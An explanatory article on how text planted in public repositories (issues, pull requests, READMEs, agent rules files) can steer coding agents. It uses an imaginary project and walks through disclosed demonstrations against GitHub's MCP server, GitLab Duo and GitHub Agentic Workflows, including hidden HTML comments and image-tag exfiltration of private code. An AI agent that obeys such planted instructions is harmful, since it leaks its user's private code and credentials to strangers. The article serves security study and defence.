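# Repository text as the entry point in disclosed attacks on coding agents

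## What does a coding agent read in a repository, and why can that text direct it?

A coding agent is a large language model that reads and edits code and can use tools such as a shell, a file editor or the interface of a code-hosting site like GitHub or GitLab. Programmers run coding agents on their own machines, and software projects run them on servers to sort bug reports, review proposed changes or write fixes. To do this work, the agent has to read the project's text, and in a public project strangers can write much of it. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers and vendors disclosed a series of attacks that start with such text. Someone plants instructions in a bug report or a project file, an agent reads them while working on someone else's task, and the agent then leaks private code, changes its own settings or reveals a credential.

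### One project and its parts

Tidebook is an imaginary open-source project that prints tide tables for harbours. Its maintainer, Ruth, keeps it in a repository on GitHub. GitHub's glossary compares a repository to a project's folder, containing all the project's files, including documentation, and each file's revision history. Tidebook's repository is public, so anyone can read it. Ruth also keeps the code for a paid forecasting service in a private repository, which only she and the people she has invited can see.

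Tomas, a sailor with a GitHub account, notices that Tidebook's tables for Brest are an hour off. He is an outsider, meaning he isn't a member of the project and has no permission to write to it. He can still open an issue, which is a public report or request with its own discussion thread. He can also fix the error himself by making a fork (a copy of the repository under his own account), editing it, and sending Ruth a pull request, which is a proposal that she take his changes into Tidebook. GitLab calls this a merge request. Tidebook's own files don't change until someone with write permission accepts the proposal. But the pull request's title, description and changed lines appear on the project's pages as soon as Tomas submits them, and an agent may read them there.

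Tidebook's README is its front page, usually the first file a visitor sees. Its rules file, which might be called CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or .cursorrules, holds standing instructions for agents. Ruth's explains how to run the tests and forbids editing the harbour data by hand. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* compares such a file to the briefing a capable new teammate gets on the first morning. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, automatically loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and by default reads AGENTS.md if a project has no CLAUDE.md. Anthropic says the contents are context for the model and nothing enforces them. To block an action whatever the model decides, a user has to use the program's settings.

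Ruth has also set up a workflow, an automated job that GitHub starts in response to an event. Labelling new issues is one of GitHub's own standard examples of a workflow, and Ruth uses a coding agent for it. When anyone opens an issue, the agent reads the report and picks a label, with nobody watching. To act on the repository, the job needs a token, a credential that stands in for a password. GitHub creates a new token for each job, limits it to the repository that contains the workflow, and lets it expire when the job ends. Ruth also made a token for herself, which she keeps on her laptop, and gave it permission for all her repositories, including the private one.

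The last part is an MCP server, a program that gives an agent tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The protocol can supply read-only data, reusable instruction templates, and functions that the model can call (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*). GitHub's MCP server lets the agent on Ruth's laptop list issues, read files and open pull requests on GitHub under her account.

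### From a request to the next action

Ruth starts the agent on her laptop and types "look at the open issues".

1. The agent's software assembles the context, the text from which the model will produce its output. It contains the vendor's standing instructions, Tidebook's rules file, descriptions of the available tools and Ruth's sentence.
2. The model outputs a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool for listing issues and "Tidebook" as its argument. The model cannot fetch anything itself. The surrounding software carries out the call, perhaps after asking Ruth to approve it.
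3. The MCP server passes the request to GitHub with Ruth's token and returns the issues, including the text that their authors typed.
4. The software adds this result to the context. Tomas's paragraph about Brest now sits in the same text as Ruth's request.
5. The model continues from all of it. Its next output may be a summary for Ruth, or it may be another tool call, for instance one that opens the file with the Brest data.

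Ruth never mentioned the Brest file. The agent opened it because of an issue it had read, and agents are useful largely because they can choose their next step in this way. If another issue contains, below a complaint about fonts, a paragraph telling any agent that reads it to look through the owner's other repositories and describe them in a pull request, the agent goes through the same five steps, and its next tool call may open the forecasting code. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this kind of attack with GitHub's MCP server, starting from a harmless request to look at a project's issues.

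The approval in step 2 can stop the attack if the user reads what she is approving. Claude Desktop, the program used in that demonstration, asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many had already chosen "Always Allow" and stopped watching the calls.

### One stream of tokens

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes that everything an agent takes in is "glued together" in one such sequence, whoever wrote it (Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and that there is no distinction inside it between data and instructions (David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL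 injection (it may be worse)*).

Agent software commonly marks where the user's message ends and a tool's result begins, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. Both measures help, but the marks are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency. No separate mechanism enforces it the way an operating system stops one user from opening another's files. David C describes marking and training as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Models also vary from run to run, as Willison points out, so planted text that fails once may work on the next try.

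Perfect labels would not solve the problem either, because Ruth often wants her agent to do what an outsider's text asks. "Please start each table at midnight" comes from a stranger, but it also specifies the job. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, describe this problem in a live project, a small game bot whose owner has a coding agent implement the features that players request. One player's request for a new command included a secret award of a million points to himself. This required no technical trick, because it relied on the agent treating the whole request as its specification.

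### Indirect prompt injection and code injection

Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while doing someone else's task. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in his CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes text that it will process. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a person tries to talk a model directly into giving an answer it should refuse. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, when it puts the developers' own data at risk.

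He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A vulnerable site inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, which lets the visitor type something that the database will execute. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix of this kind, and he therefore considers the similarity between the names dangerous.

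Both kinds of attack can arrive through the same issue. If Ruth's workflow pastes the title of each new issue into a shell command, an attacker can write a title that the shell will execute. This is ordinary code injection, which involves no model, and Ruth can fix it by passing the title to the shell as plain data. Nakibly and Babo left such payloads out of their study for this reason. If the workflow instead gives the title to an agent with shell access, and the title leads the agent to run a command, the attack is indirect prompt injection. Every program involved may be working as its developers intended. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the Invariant Labs case did not depend on a bug in the server.

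David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Ruth's agent is the deputy because it holds her token and Tomas does not. Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but in his view a language model is inherently confusable, so designers should assume that someone will deceive it and should limit what it can do when that happens.

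### Three conditions for data theft

An agent that obeys a stranger does not necessarily give anything away. Willison names three conditions that together make theft easy, and calls the combination the "lethal trifecta":

- the agent has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

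The agent on Ruth's laptop meets all of these conditions. Her token gives it access to the forecasting code, anyone can write the issues, and the agent can write in Tidebook's public pull requests, where the attacker can read it. Willison remarked in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server provided all three by itself. He had worried mainly about users who combined several servers.

A way to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison counts any web request, even one that loads an image, and any link the user might click. On a code-hosting site, an agent can send data out by posting a comment. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* describes a scenario in which a developer asks an agent to review a stranger's merge request, and text planted in the changed code leads the agent to post the developer's private login key as a review comment.

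Removing any one condition prevents the theft. If Ruth's token covered only Tidebook, the agent might still obey the paragraph under the font complaint, but it could not open the forecasting code. It could do other damage, however, and GitLab defines the trifecta differently to include that. GitLab's version replaces external communication with action without human approval, and counts the power to modify systems alongside access to private data. An agent that deletes issues on a stranger's instructions meets GitLab's conditions even if it sends nothing out. Willison's version describes data theft more exactly.

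### Hidden text

The author of a GitHub issue writes it in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and lists, and GitHub turns this source into the formatted page that people read. The page leaves out some of the source, such as HTML comments, which are passages between two markers that a browser does not display. Most agents receive the source rather than the page. So Tomas could write a truthful report about Brest and include an HTML comment addressed to Tidebook's labelling agent, and Ruth would see only the report about Brest.

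Nakibly and Babo write that the maintainer and the agent read two different documents. In one of their examples, someone opened an issue in July 2026 in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The issue looked like an ordinary bug report on the page, but its source also contained instructions to the agent that the project uses to spot duplicate issues. The instructions were an attempt to expose the workflow's token.

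HTML comments attract little suspicion because projects routinely use them, for example to put guidance in the forms that contributors fill in. Other ways to hide text include invisible Unicode characters and formulas coloured to match the page. Nakibly and Babo searched READMEs for all these methods and found that HTML comments accounted for nearly all the hidden text meant for AI agents.

Whether a comment reaches the model depends on the software that passes the text along. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports that GitHub removes HTML comments from an issue before passing the text to its Copilot agent, so the security firm had to look for another hiding place for its demonstration. Claude Code removes most HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md file that it loads automatically, but Anthropic notes that the agent still sees them if it later opens the same file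 with its reading tool.

A maintainer who notices a planted instruction is unlikely to assign the issue to an agent, so Trail of Bits hid its instruction from the maintainer. But Ruth's labelling workflow starts before she has seen the issue, so an attacker who targets it could leave the instruction visible.

### Demonstrations, attempts and incidents

Disclosed attacks include researchers' demonstrations, vendors' advisories about flaws in their products, bug bounty reports, and real incidents. Advisories often come with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In a bug bounty report, someone tells a company about a flaw in return for payment. In a real incident, planted text affects the agent of someone who never agreed to a test.

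The Invariant Labs case was a demonstration. The researchers used demo repositories, planted the issue and typed the request themselves, so no outside victim lost any data. They showed that a stranger's issue could lead a commercial agent of May 2025, running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to leak data publicly, but not how often anyone tries this. Vendors' statements have a similar limit. When GitHub (2025) added secret scanning to its MCP server, it acknowledged that READMEs, issues and pull request comments can carry instructions that trick agents into disclosing credentials. That confirms that the attack is possible but doesn't identify any victims.

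Many cases are ambiguous because someone has planted text in a live project, and nobody can tell from the public page whether an agent obeyed it or what its author wanted. Nakibly and Babo excluded owners testing their own agents in their own repositories, as well as declared security tests that could do no harm, such as one that directs the agent to an address that cannot receive data. They counted probes that send data to the request-capture services researchers often use, since these services can receive real secrets as easily as fake ones. They also counted text that is labeled as a test but instructs the agent to run commands, because an attacker could easily add the same label.

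## Why can outsiders write so cheaply to text that agents read?

Strangers can write to public projects because most maintainers want to hear from them. Tomas noticed that the Brest tables were wrong when Ruth hadn't, and he might not have told her if he'd had to apply for membership first. GitHub and GitLab therefore let anyone with an account post to a public project unless its maintainers decide otherwise. Maintainers later had agents read these posts.

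Sending an email is just as easy as writing to a public repository, and an assistant that sorts someone's inbox reads strangers' text all day. A public repository differs mainly in how much an attacker can see. Attackers can often read the agent's instructions and list of tools before they write anything, and its public replies afterwards.

### What an account with no standing may do

GitHub assigns permissions by role, and the lowest role is read. Everybody can read a public repository, and GitHub's *Creating an issue* lists read access as the requirement for opening an issue, provided the project has issues turned on. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, people with the read role can also fork the repository, send pull requests from the fork, join discussions and review other people's pull requests. In a public repository, they can also edit the wiki unless maintainers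 restrict it.

People with the read role can also edit their own comments. Someone could post a harmless remark, wait for Ruth to read it, and edit it the next day to add instructions for her agent. Removing text requires more permissions than posting it. The triage role, which GitHub recommends for people who sort issues and pull requests, lets them close an issue or hide a comment, but only an admin can delete an issue.

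Pull requests are almost as open. GitHub's *Creating a pull request from a fork* explains that a user who proposes a change to a public repository needs write access to the branch that the change comes from. Tomas owns his fork, so he already has that access and needs nothing from Ruth until he wants his change merged.

A maintainer may also have to approve the workflows that a pull request would start. By default, GitHub holds these back for anyone who has never had a change merged into the repository, until a person with write permission lets them run. The rule has large gaps:

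- It doesn't apply to workflows that use an event called `pull_request_target`. These run in the context of the project's own branch, which GitHub treats as trusted, so they start whoever sent the pull request.
- A contributor with one merged change no longer needs approval. GitHub warns that a malicious user could qualify by getting a typo fix accepted.
- The setting concerns pull requests. Ruth's labelling agent starts when someone opens an issue, so nobody has to approve its run.

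GitHub describes the approval policies as a way to limit unexpected use of computing resources, not as a check on what an agent reads.

GitLab works similarly. In *Public fork MR permission clarification*, Malcolm proposed correcting GitLab's documentation because it didn't mention that anyone can fork a public project and open a merge request without being a member. He called this a core feature of GitLab. An older edition of GitLab's *Permissions* says that all users can create issues and comment on public projects. Maintainers can turn off individual features, according to GitLab's *Project and group visibility*.

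### Who writes and whose agent reads

So far, Ruth's agent has been reading text that Tomas writes. But Ruth writes Tidebook's README, code and rules file, and the agents of people who want to use Tidebook read those. Nakibly and Babo separate these two cases because they have different victims. An instruction planted in an issue or pull request usually threatens the project, whose agents may hold a token for the repository. One planted in a README threatens visitors, who may be running their agents on their own laptops.

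Anyone can write in someone else's issue tracker, whereas an attack through a README needs a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users. An attacker can become a maintainer in a minute by creating a new repository, but it will have no users, so the attacker has to give people a reason to open it.

Many people who are outsiders to a project also run agents that read its text. When Ruth asks her agent to add somebody else's mapping library to Tidebook, the agent reads the README of a project where she is an outsider. If Tomas has his own agent and tells it to fix one of Tidebook's open issues, it will read text written by other outsiders to Tidebook, which exposes him to them.

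Outsiders can also use a pull request to submit the kind of file that owners normally write. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that review pull requests automatically. In some configurations, the review job fetches the proposed version of the project, including any CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the contributor has added, and the agent loads that file as standing instructions before it starts the review. The contributor can therefore instruct the agent that is judging the contribution before any maintainer has accepted it. If a maintainer merges the file, visitors' agents also read it, as part of the official project.

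### What each route costs an attacker

Writing to an open-source project used to take more effort. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, contributors had to subscribe to a mailing list, learn the community's habits, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. This kept out many people with something to offer, but most of those who got through had engaged with the project. Pull requests made contributing much easier, and *Before GitHub* says GitHub made it understandable to people who had never joined a development mailing list. People using generative AI can now produce a pull request in seconds.

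Reviewing a pull request still takes a person about as long as it ever did. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million by mid-2026. Maintainers accepted all of those, so the figure doesn't measure spam or attacks, but it helps explain why maintainers have an agent read pull requests first. GitHub said in February 2026 that it was exploring automated triage to check contributions against a project's guidelines. Because outsiders can submit text so easily, maintainers also have a reason to install the agents that an attacker needs.

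The table compares the routes into a repository with some other places where an AI agent might read a stranger's text. Money is hardly an obstacle in any of these cases. The cases differ in what access the attacker needs and who must act before an agent reads the text.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What must happen before an agent reads it | Whose agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting an issue | A free account | Nothing more, if a workflow runs an agent on new issues; otherwise someone points an agent at the issues | The maintainers' |
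| Proposing a file from a fork | A free account and a fork | A workflow starts, in some cases after a maintainer approves it, or someone asks an agent for a review | The maintainers' |
| Publishing a repository and attracting visitors | A free account, and something people want | A visitor opens the repository with an agent | Visitors' |
| Getting a change merged | A change that looks worth accepting, and patience | Someone with write permission accepts it | The maintainers' and visitors' |
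| Sending an email | The recipient's address | The message gets past the spam filter | The recipient's |
| Posting in a company chat | Membership, a guest invitation or a stolen account | Someone admits the attacker, unless the account is stolen | Colleagues' |
| Editing a shared document | A link or invitation that permits editing | The owner shares the document | Other readers' |
| Publishing a web page | Somewhere to host it | An agent finds the page through a search or a link | Any visitor's |

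Opening an issue and sending an email take the least effort, and about the same amount. Someone usually controls who can access company chats and shared documents. A web page is easy to publish, but as with a new repository, the attacker has to wait for an agent to visit it. Getting a change merged takes the most work of the repository routes, although a correct typo fix may be enough to gain contributor status.

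The rough figures available don't suggest that text aimed at AI is much more common on GitHub than on the web. Nakibly and Babo found about 16 pieces of hidden AI-directed text per million issues, pull requests and comments, which they compare with roughly 13 per million pages in an earlier study of the open web. The comparison is loose because the web study searched for suspicious phrases while theirs searched for concealed text, and because two thirds of what they found on GitHub were notes that projects had left for their own agents.

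### Where a repository differs from an inbox

If sending an email is as easy as opening an issue, ease of access doesn't make repositories a special risk. Neither does openness by default, since anyone can write to an email address until its owner blocks them. The agent's job is only a slightly better reason to treat repositories differently. An agent that labels issues or reviews code has to read what strangers write, so nobody can simply tell it to ignore outsiders, but the same is true of an assistant that answers customers' emails. A coding agent may go further in acting on what it reads, because an issue can serve as its specification, as with the game bot.

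A clearer difference is that an attacker can read how a public project's agent is set up, because the project's workflows are files in its repository. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 public workflows that use AI-assisted components and wrote a program to trace where outsiders' text goes in each one. The program checks which event starts the workflow, where an issue's title or body enters the agent's prompt, and what the workflow does with the agent's output. The researchers judged 496 of the cases it reported to be exploitable. They needed no access to the projects beyond these public files, which an attacker could also read.

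One example is the workflow that labelled new issues in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The workflow file contained the prompt and inserted the issue's title and body directly below it. It also contained a setting that let any GitHub user trigger the agent, and the step that applied the labels the agent chose. An attacker could read all of these details in the repository, but would normally have to guess at them when targeting a company's email assistant.

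Targets are also easy to find. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues used GitHub's code search to find workflow files that mention the vendors' ready-made agent components. They got roughly 30,300 results for Anthropic's Claude Code, 2,200 for Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI. Some of those workflows may be inactive or may never run on an outsider's post, but an attacker can open each file and check. About a fifth of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found use such details, naming the target agent's actual tools or output fields.

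Attackers can also copy a public workflow. For their research, Isbarov and colleagues built a program that creates temporary GitHub repositories, installs vendors' workflows in them and runs attacks there. An attacker could use the same method to test attacks on a close replica of the target and send only the version that worked. An attacker could also test attacks on a commercial email assistant by opening an account with the same service, but that account would lack the victim's own instructions. With a public repository, the attacker can often copy those instructions too.

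An agent that triages issues or reviews code normally reports through public comments, which can also carry data to an attacker. An email assistant can also leak data by replying to the sender, but a company can at least have a person check messages that leave the organisation. On a public repository, every comment leaves the organisation. According to GitHub's role table, people with read access can also view the project's workflow runs. GitHub automatically masks secrets in the logs, but an attacker may still be able to see whether the agent ran and what it did, and then try again with different wording.

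Finally, posts in a repository stay online. An agent may come across an old issue months later, when somebody asks it to look for duplicates or work through the backlog. An email assistant will probably read a message once, when it arrives. Persistence therefore distinguishes a repository from an inbox, but web pages have it too.

The visible workflow files and the public replies are therefore the strongest reasons to treat repositories differently. Both depend on the project being public, and the workflow files matter only if the project's agent is set up in one. Ruth's laptop agent isn't, so an attacker can't look up what instructions she gives it or which tools she has connected, and would have to guess, as someone attacking an inbox does.

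### What maintainers can close, and what they lose

Attackers on GitHub have some disadvantages too. They need an account, and each post appears under that account's name, whereas an email's sender name can be forged. GitHub can also check how old an account is and whether its owner has contributed to the project before. Still, the name identifies only an account, which may be a day old or stolen. When Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, set a limit on pull requests for GRASS, a mapping program, he left the list of exempt contributors empty so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account.

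Since February 2026, GitHub has given maintainers several new ways to restrict what outsiders do. It designed most of them to reduce the volume of low-quality contributions, so they are of limited use against an attacker, who may need only one post.

The cap on open pull requests shows the problem best. Since June 2026, maintainers have been able to limit how many pull requests each person without write permission may have open at once, to any number from 1 to 1,000. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce noise and unnecessary review. Rouault (2026), in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*, chose 3 for MapServer, another mapping project, because agents were sending pull requests that he was unwilling to review. Choinière chose 20, to avoid bothering existing contributors. Either limit leaves room for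 one malicious proposal, and draft pull requests don't count toward it. GitHub acknowledges that the cap also doesn't stop someone from posting across hundreds of repositories. The cap places little burden on honest contributors, especially as a project can exempt up to 100 of them.

Closing a channel completely does more. In February, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that a project could turn off pull requests or let only collaborators (people with write permission) create them. If Ruth chose the second option, Tomas could no longer propose his correction or submit a rules file. But he could still comment on other people's pull requests, and an agent that reviews those pull requests may read his comments.

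GitHub added the equivalent setting for issues on 29 June. When it is on, people without write permission can't create issues through any of the site's usual entry points, according to GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026). In August, GitHub extended the permission to trusted helpers with the triage role (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). The restriction would have stopped the Invariant Labs demonstration, which began with a stranger's new issue, but it would also have stopped Tomas from reporting the error in the Brest tables. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) notes that a newcomer's first useful contribution may be a bug report. The setting is off unless an admin turns it on, and the announcement covers only new issues, so it may not stop comments on existing ones.

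A maintainer can also block comments with the older temporary limits described in GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository*. These last from 24 hours to six months and cover issues, pull requests, comments and edits to earlier comments. The mildest level affects only accounts less than a day old that have no prior contributions, so an attacker can avoid it by waiting until the account is a day old. The middle level requires an earlier contribution to the project's main branch, and the strictest blocks everyone without write permission. GitHub intended these limits as cooling-off periods. If a project kept renewing the strictest one, people without write permission could read the repository but not contribute to it.

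Some maintainers have accepted a version of that. GitHub reports that the terminal program Ghostty was moving to invitation-only contributions, and that the curl data-transfer project ended its reward programme for bug reports after a surge of AI-generated ones that each took hours to check. Others object to the whole approach. Visual Studio Magazine quotes a developer who called the February settings "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) and said they would keep new people from contributing. The developer wanted GitHub to detect pull requests created by AI agents and let owners block those instead. That might help with volume, but it would do little about planted instructions, which a person can type by hand. Another developer replied that the feature was "just a tool" and that maintainers had always been free to refuse contributions. GitHub concedes that restrictions can most affect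 first-time contributors acting in good faith, and says it made the settings optional for this reason.

A project can also leave posting open but restrict what a post can trigger. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let administrators choose which people and which events may start workflows. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes them as a public preview that may change. The rules can, for example, block `pull_request_target` across an organisation or stop people with only the read role from triggering workflows. This suits the problem better than a cap on posts, because Tomas could still report his error without starting Ruth's agent.

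Since 28 July, GitHub has also automatically held public-repository workflow runs it considers potentially malicious until someone with write permission approves them. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), GitHub hasn't disclosed what it looks for. GitHub linked the measure to attackers who use stolen credentials to upload malicious workflow files. An outsider who plants text in an issue doesn't change the workflow file, so maintainers have no particular reason to expect the hold to catch such an attack.

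The components that run the agents could check who triggered them, but few offer a setting for it. Wang and colleagues found explicit controls for this in 21 of the 1,033 components they examined from GitHub's marketplace and code searches. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because 301 of the components did not use a language model and only 160 ran an agent that could act by itself. But even if all 21 were among those 160, about seven in eight of the 160 would lack such a setting.

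All these controls belong to the project, so they can protect Ruth from a malicious outsider but can't protect a visitor whose agent opens a malicious repository. They also tend to remove the convenience that led Ruth to install an agent. Isbarov and colleagues point out that when each run needs a maintainer's approval, withholding it prevents every attack they studied but leaves the contributor without an automated review. Approving the run exposes the agent again. To approve runs safely, Ruth would have to read each issue first, including the parts that GitHub's page doesn't show, and she could then pick the label herself.

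## How did public issues and merge requests leak private code?

An agent that reads a public issue or merge request can have access to private repositories that the person who wrote the text does not. In three demonstrations disclosed in 2025 and 2026, security researchers obtained private data by planting text for such an agent to read. One agent ran in a desktop program, one in a chat panel on GitLab's website, and one in an automated job on GitHub.

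### GitHub's MCP server

In May 2025, Invariant Labs staged its attack in a public repository containing a simple Pac-Man game, where anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. It wrote the planted issue in plain English, without any technical trick, and presented it as a favour to the game's author. The issue contained praise for the project and a request to add more information about the author and a list of the author's other repositories to the README. It also included a statement that the author didn't care about privacy, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

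The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues. This request didn't limit the agent to that repository, because the server works through the user's own account, as heise online explains.

The agent collected details from the private repositories and put them into a pull request for the game's README, which the attacker could read without anyone merging it. The pull request named private repositories and included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. These are personal details rather than code, but the agent had to read private repositories to find them, and an attacker could have used another issue to request code. The secret scanning that GitHub added to the server in 2025 detects credentials, so it probably would not have blocked the salary.

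By default, Claude Desktop would have asked for confirmation before the agent read a private repository and again before it created the pull request. A user who has chosen "Always Allow" consented in advance, without knowing what the agent would read. Ruth might let her agent open pull requests without asking because she expects them to correct tide tables, but the same permission would cover one that describes her forecasting code.

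Asking the user to approve every action doesn't fully solve the problem either. DevClass notes that under the MCP specification, people should approve tool calls, but heavy users of an agent get so many requests that checking them becomes a burden. A prompt to open a pull request also looks routine until the user sees what the agent has written in it.

Invariant Labs announced a "critical vulnerability" affecting GitHub's server but found no flaw in the server's code. The server had returned an issue, then read files and opened a pull request, both within the user's permissions. In an older kind of attack, called tool poisoning, the attacker tampers with an MCP tool. Here every tool was trustworthy, and the harm came from the order in which the agent used them. Another model or desktop program could produce the same sequence. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem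 by patching the server, and that protection had to come from whatever controls the agent's actions during a session.

It also argued that better model training wouldn't be enough. Claude 4 Opus was new and had extensive safety training, but a fairly simple request still misled it. Training can make a model more suspicious in general, but it can't account for what each user considers acceptable. Ruth may want her agent to copy a function from her private repository into Tidebook, but the same steps would be a leak if Tomas had asked for them.

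Invariant Labs sold software for controlling agents, so this conclusion suited its business. The reasoning is sound regardless of the product, but it slightly understates the server's responsibility. A server can't determine why an agent requests a file, but it can limit which posts it returns. DevClass describes a proposal to return only posts by people with write access, which it considered crude because this would also exclude useful contributions. GitHub's server later gained a restrictive "lockdown mode". heise online partly blamed careless users and the protocol's poor handling of logins and sessions. Carelessness may have contributed, but the attack didn't exploit any weakness in logins or sessions.

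Invariant Labs therefore had no patch to offer users. It advised them to limit the agent to the repositories it needed and suggested a rule allowing only one repository per session.

### GitLab Duo

GitLab Duo is an assistant built into GitLab. When the security company Legit Security tested it, Duo ran on Anthropic's Claude and answered questions about code and merge requests in a chat panel. Legit Security reported an attack on Duo to GitLab on 12 February 2025 and published the details on 22 May, four days before Invariant Labs published details of its own attack.

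According to Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, the researchers planted instructions in the following places:

- descriptions of merge requests and issues, and the comments below them;
- commit messages, which are the notes that accompany saved changes;
- source code.

GitLab Duo responded to text planted in issues, merge requests, commit messages and source code because it processed the whole context of a page to give useful answers. An outsider can supply all of these, including code and commit messages through a merge request. In the main demonstration, the researchers hid instructions in the source code of a merge request to a public project.

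The victim asked Duo an ordinary question about the file. Duo answered with the victim's access rights, so it could see private code that the attacker couldn't. According to GitLab's documentation, users could ask about a merge request without having it open, so text in a public project could direct Duo to a merge request in a private one. Legit Security observed that merge request addresses follow a simple pattern. An attacker would presumably still need the private project's name, whereas the agent in the GitHub demonstration could find the user's repositories itself.

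Duo didn't have to post anything to leak the code. The victim's browser sent it out while displaying the answer:

1. The planted text led Duo to take the changes from the private merge request and encode them as a string of characters that fits into a web address.
2. Duo's answer included an HTML image tag, which tells a browser to load a picture. The picture's address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the encoded code.
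3. GitLab's chat panel displayed the answer line by line as it arrived, and treated the tag as a real part of the page.
4. The browser tried to load the picture, and the request delivered the code to the attacker's server.

The attack worked without the victim clicking on anything, even if the picture didn't exist. GitLab ran the answer through DOMPurify, a standard library that removes dangerous HTML. DOMPurify is good at removing the scripts that attackers usually try to insert, but by default it leaves images, forms and links in place. Approval prompts like those in Claude Desktop would have helped little with this last step, since the browser was only displaying an answer the user had asked for.

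GitLab changed the panel so that it no longer renders tags, such as images or forms, that point to sites outside gitlab.com. Legit Security confirmed that this stopped the attack. GitLab also accepted that the planted instructions were a security issue in themselves, and told Legit Security that it had fixed both problems. However, the patch that Legit Security describes changes only how Duo's answers appear. It doesn't stop Duo from reading strangers' text or reduce what Duo can see.

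That patch would not help either when the text of the answer itself misleads the user. Legit Security had also used hidden text to make Duo recommend a malicious software package and present a malicious merge request as safe.

A bug bounty report from 1 June, ten days after Legit Security's publication, can be used to check the fix. In *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request*, rogerace (2025) examined a different feature, in which users ask Duo to review a merge request and Duo posts its review as a comment. Any earlier comment in the discussion could influence the review, no matter who wrote it.

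In rogerace's test, a project member had linked to a confidential issue in the discussion of a public merge request. Outsiders could see the link but not the issue's title. As an outsider, rogerace then wrote a comment instructing Duo to look up the titles of linked issues and mention them in its review. When the member requested a review, Duo followed the instructions, and the title appeared in a public comment. The member couldn't see the instructions because rogerace had written them in a link notation that displays only a short label. GitLab had closed an earlier report about this way of hiding text as informative. rogerace thought this was fair, since at the time the method only hid part of a comment.

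rogerace also tried many reviews without the planted comment. Duo never looked up the title in those, and at most reminded people to check the linked issue. The planted text therefore seems to have caused the leak.

This leak was much smaller than Legit Security's. It revealed only a title, in a project rogerace had set up with experimental features turned on, and it worked only because somebody had already posted the link. rogerace rated the damage to confidentiality as low. But the attack needed no image, so GitLab's display change couldn't have stopped it. Duo still followed a stranger's instructions with a member's access rights, and it leaked the title through its own public review.

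### GitLost

In both the GitHub and GitLab cases, a person had to ask the agent for something before the planted text could work. In July 2026, Noma Security published an attack on an agent that starts by itself. The attack targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature in preview since February 2026 that lets a project describe an automated job in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out. In *GitLost*, Levi describes the attacker as "unauthenticated", which is slightly misleading because opening an issue on GitHub requires an account. However, the account needs no connection to the organisation under attack.

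The planted issue, which MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces from the public test, looked like a note from a sales executive after a meeting. It asked for a new colour on the login page, then for the contents of the README in the public repository, and finally for the contents of the same file in a private one. The attacker had placed the commands among more ordinary requests. Anyone who opened the issue could see them, though Levi describes them as hidden.

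Assigning the issue started the workflow, which had the agent read the title and body and reply with a comment, so answering the questions in the issue was the agent's job. Levi says a GitHub automation made the assignment, while MCP Directory says the researchers did it themselves. Either way, an outsider who only opened the issue would have had to wait for someone or something else to assign it. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers.

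The agent reached GitHub through the same MCP server as in the Invariant Labs demonstration, this time in read-only mode. It could see the private repository only because the researchers had given it additional access. By default, according to GitHub's documentation, these agents can read the repository they work in and public repositories. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a workflow needs a personal access token to read further ones. A real project would therefore be vulnerable only if its workflow combined:

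- a trigger that can start the agent on an outsider's issue;
- a token that also covers private repositories;
- permission to publish a comment without a person's approval.

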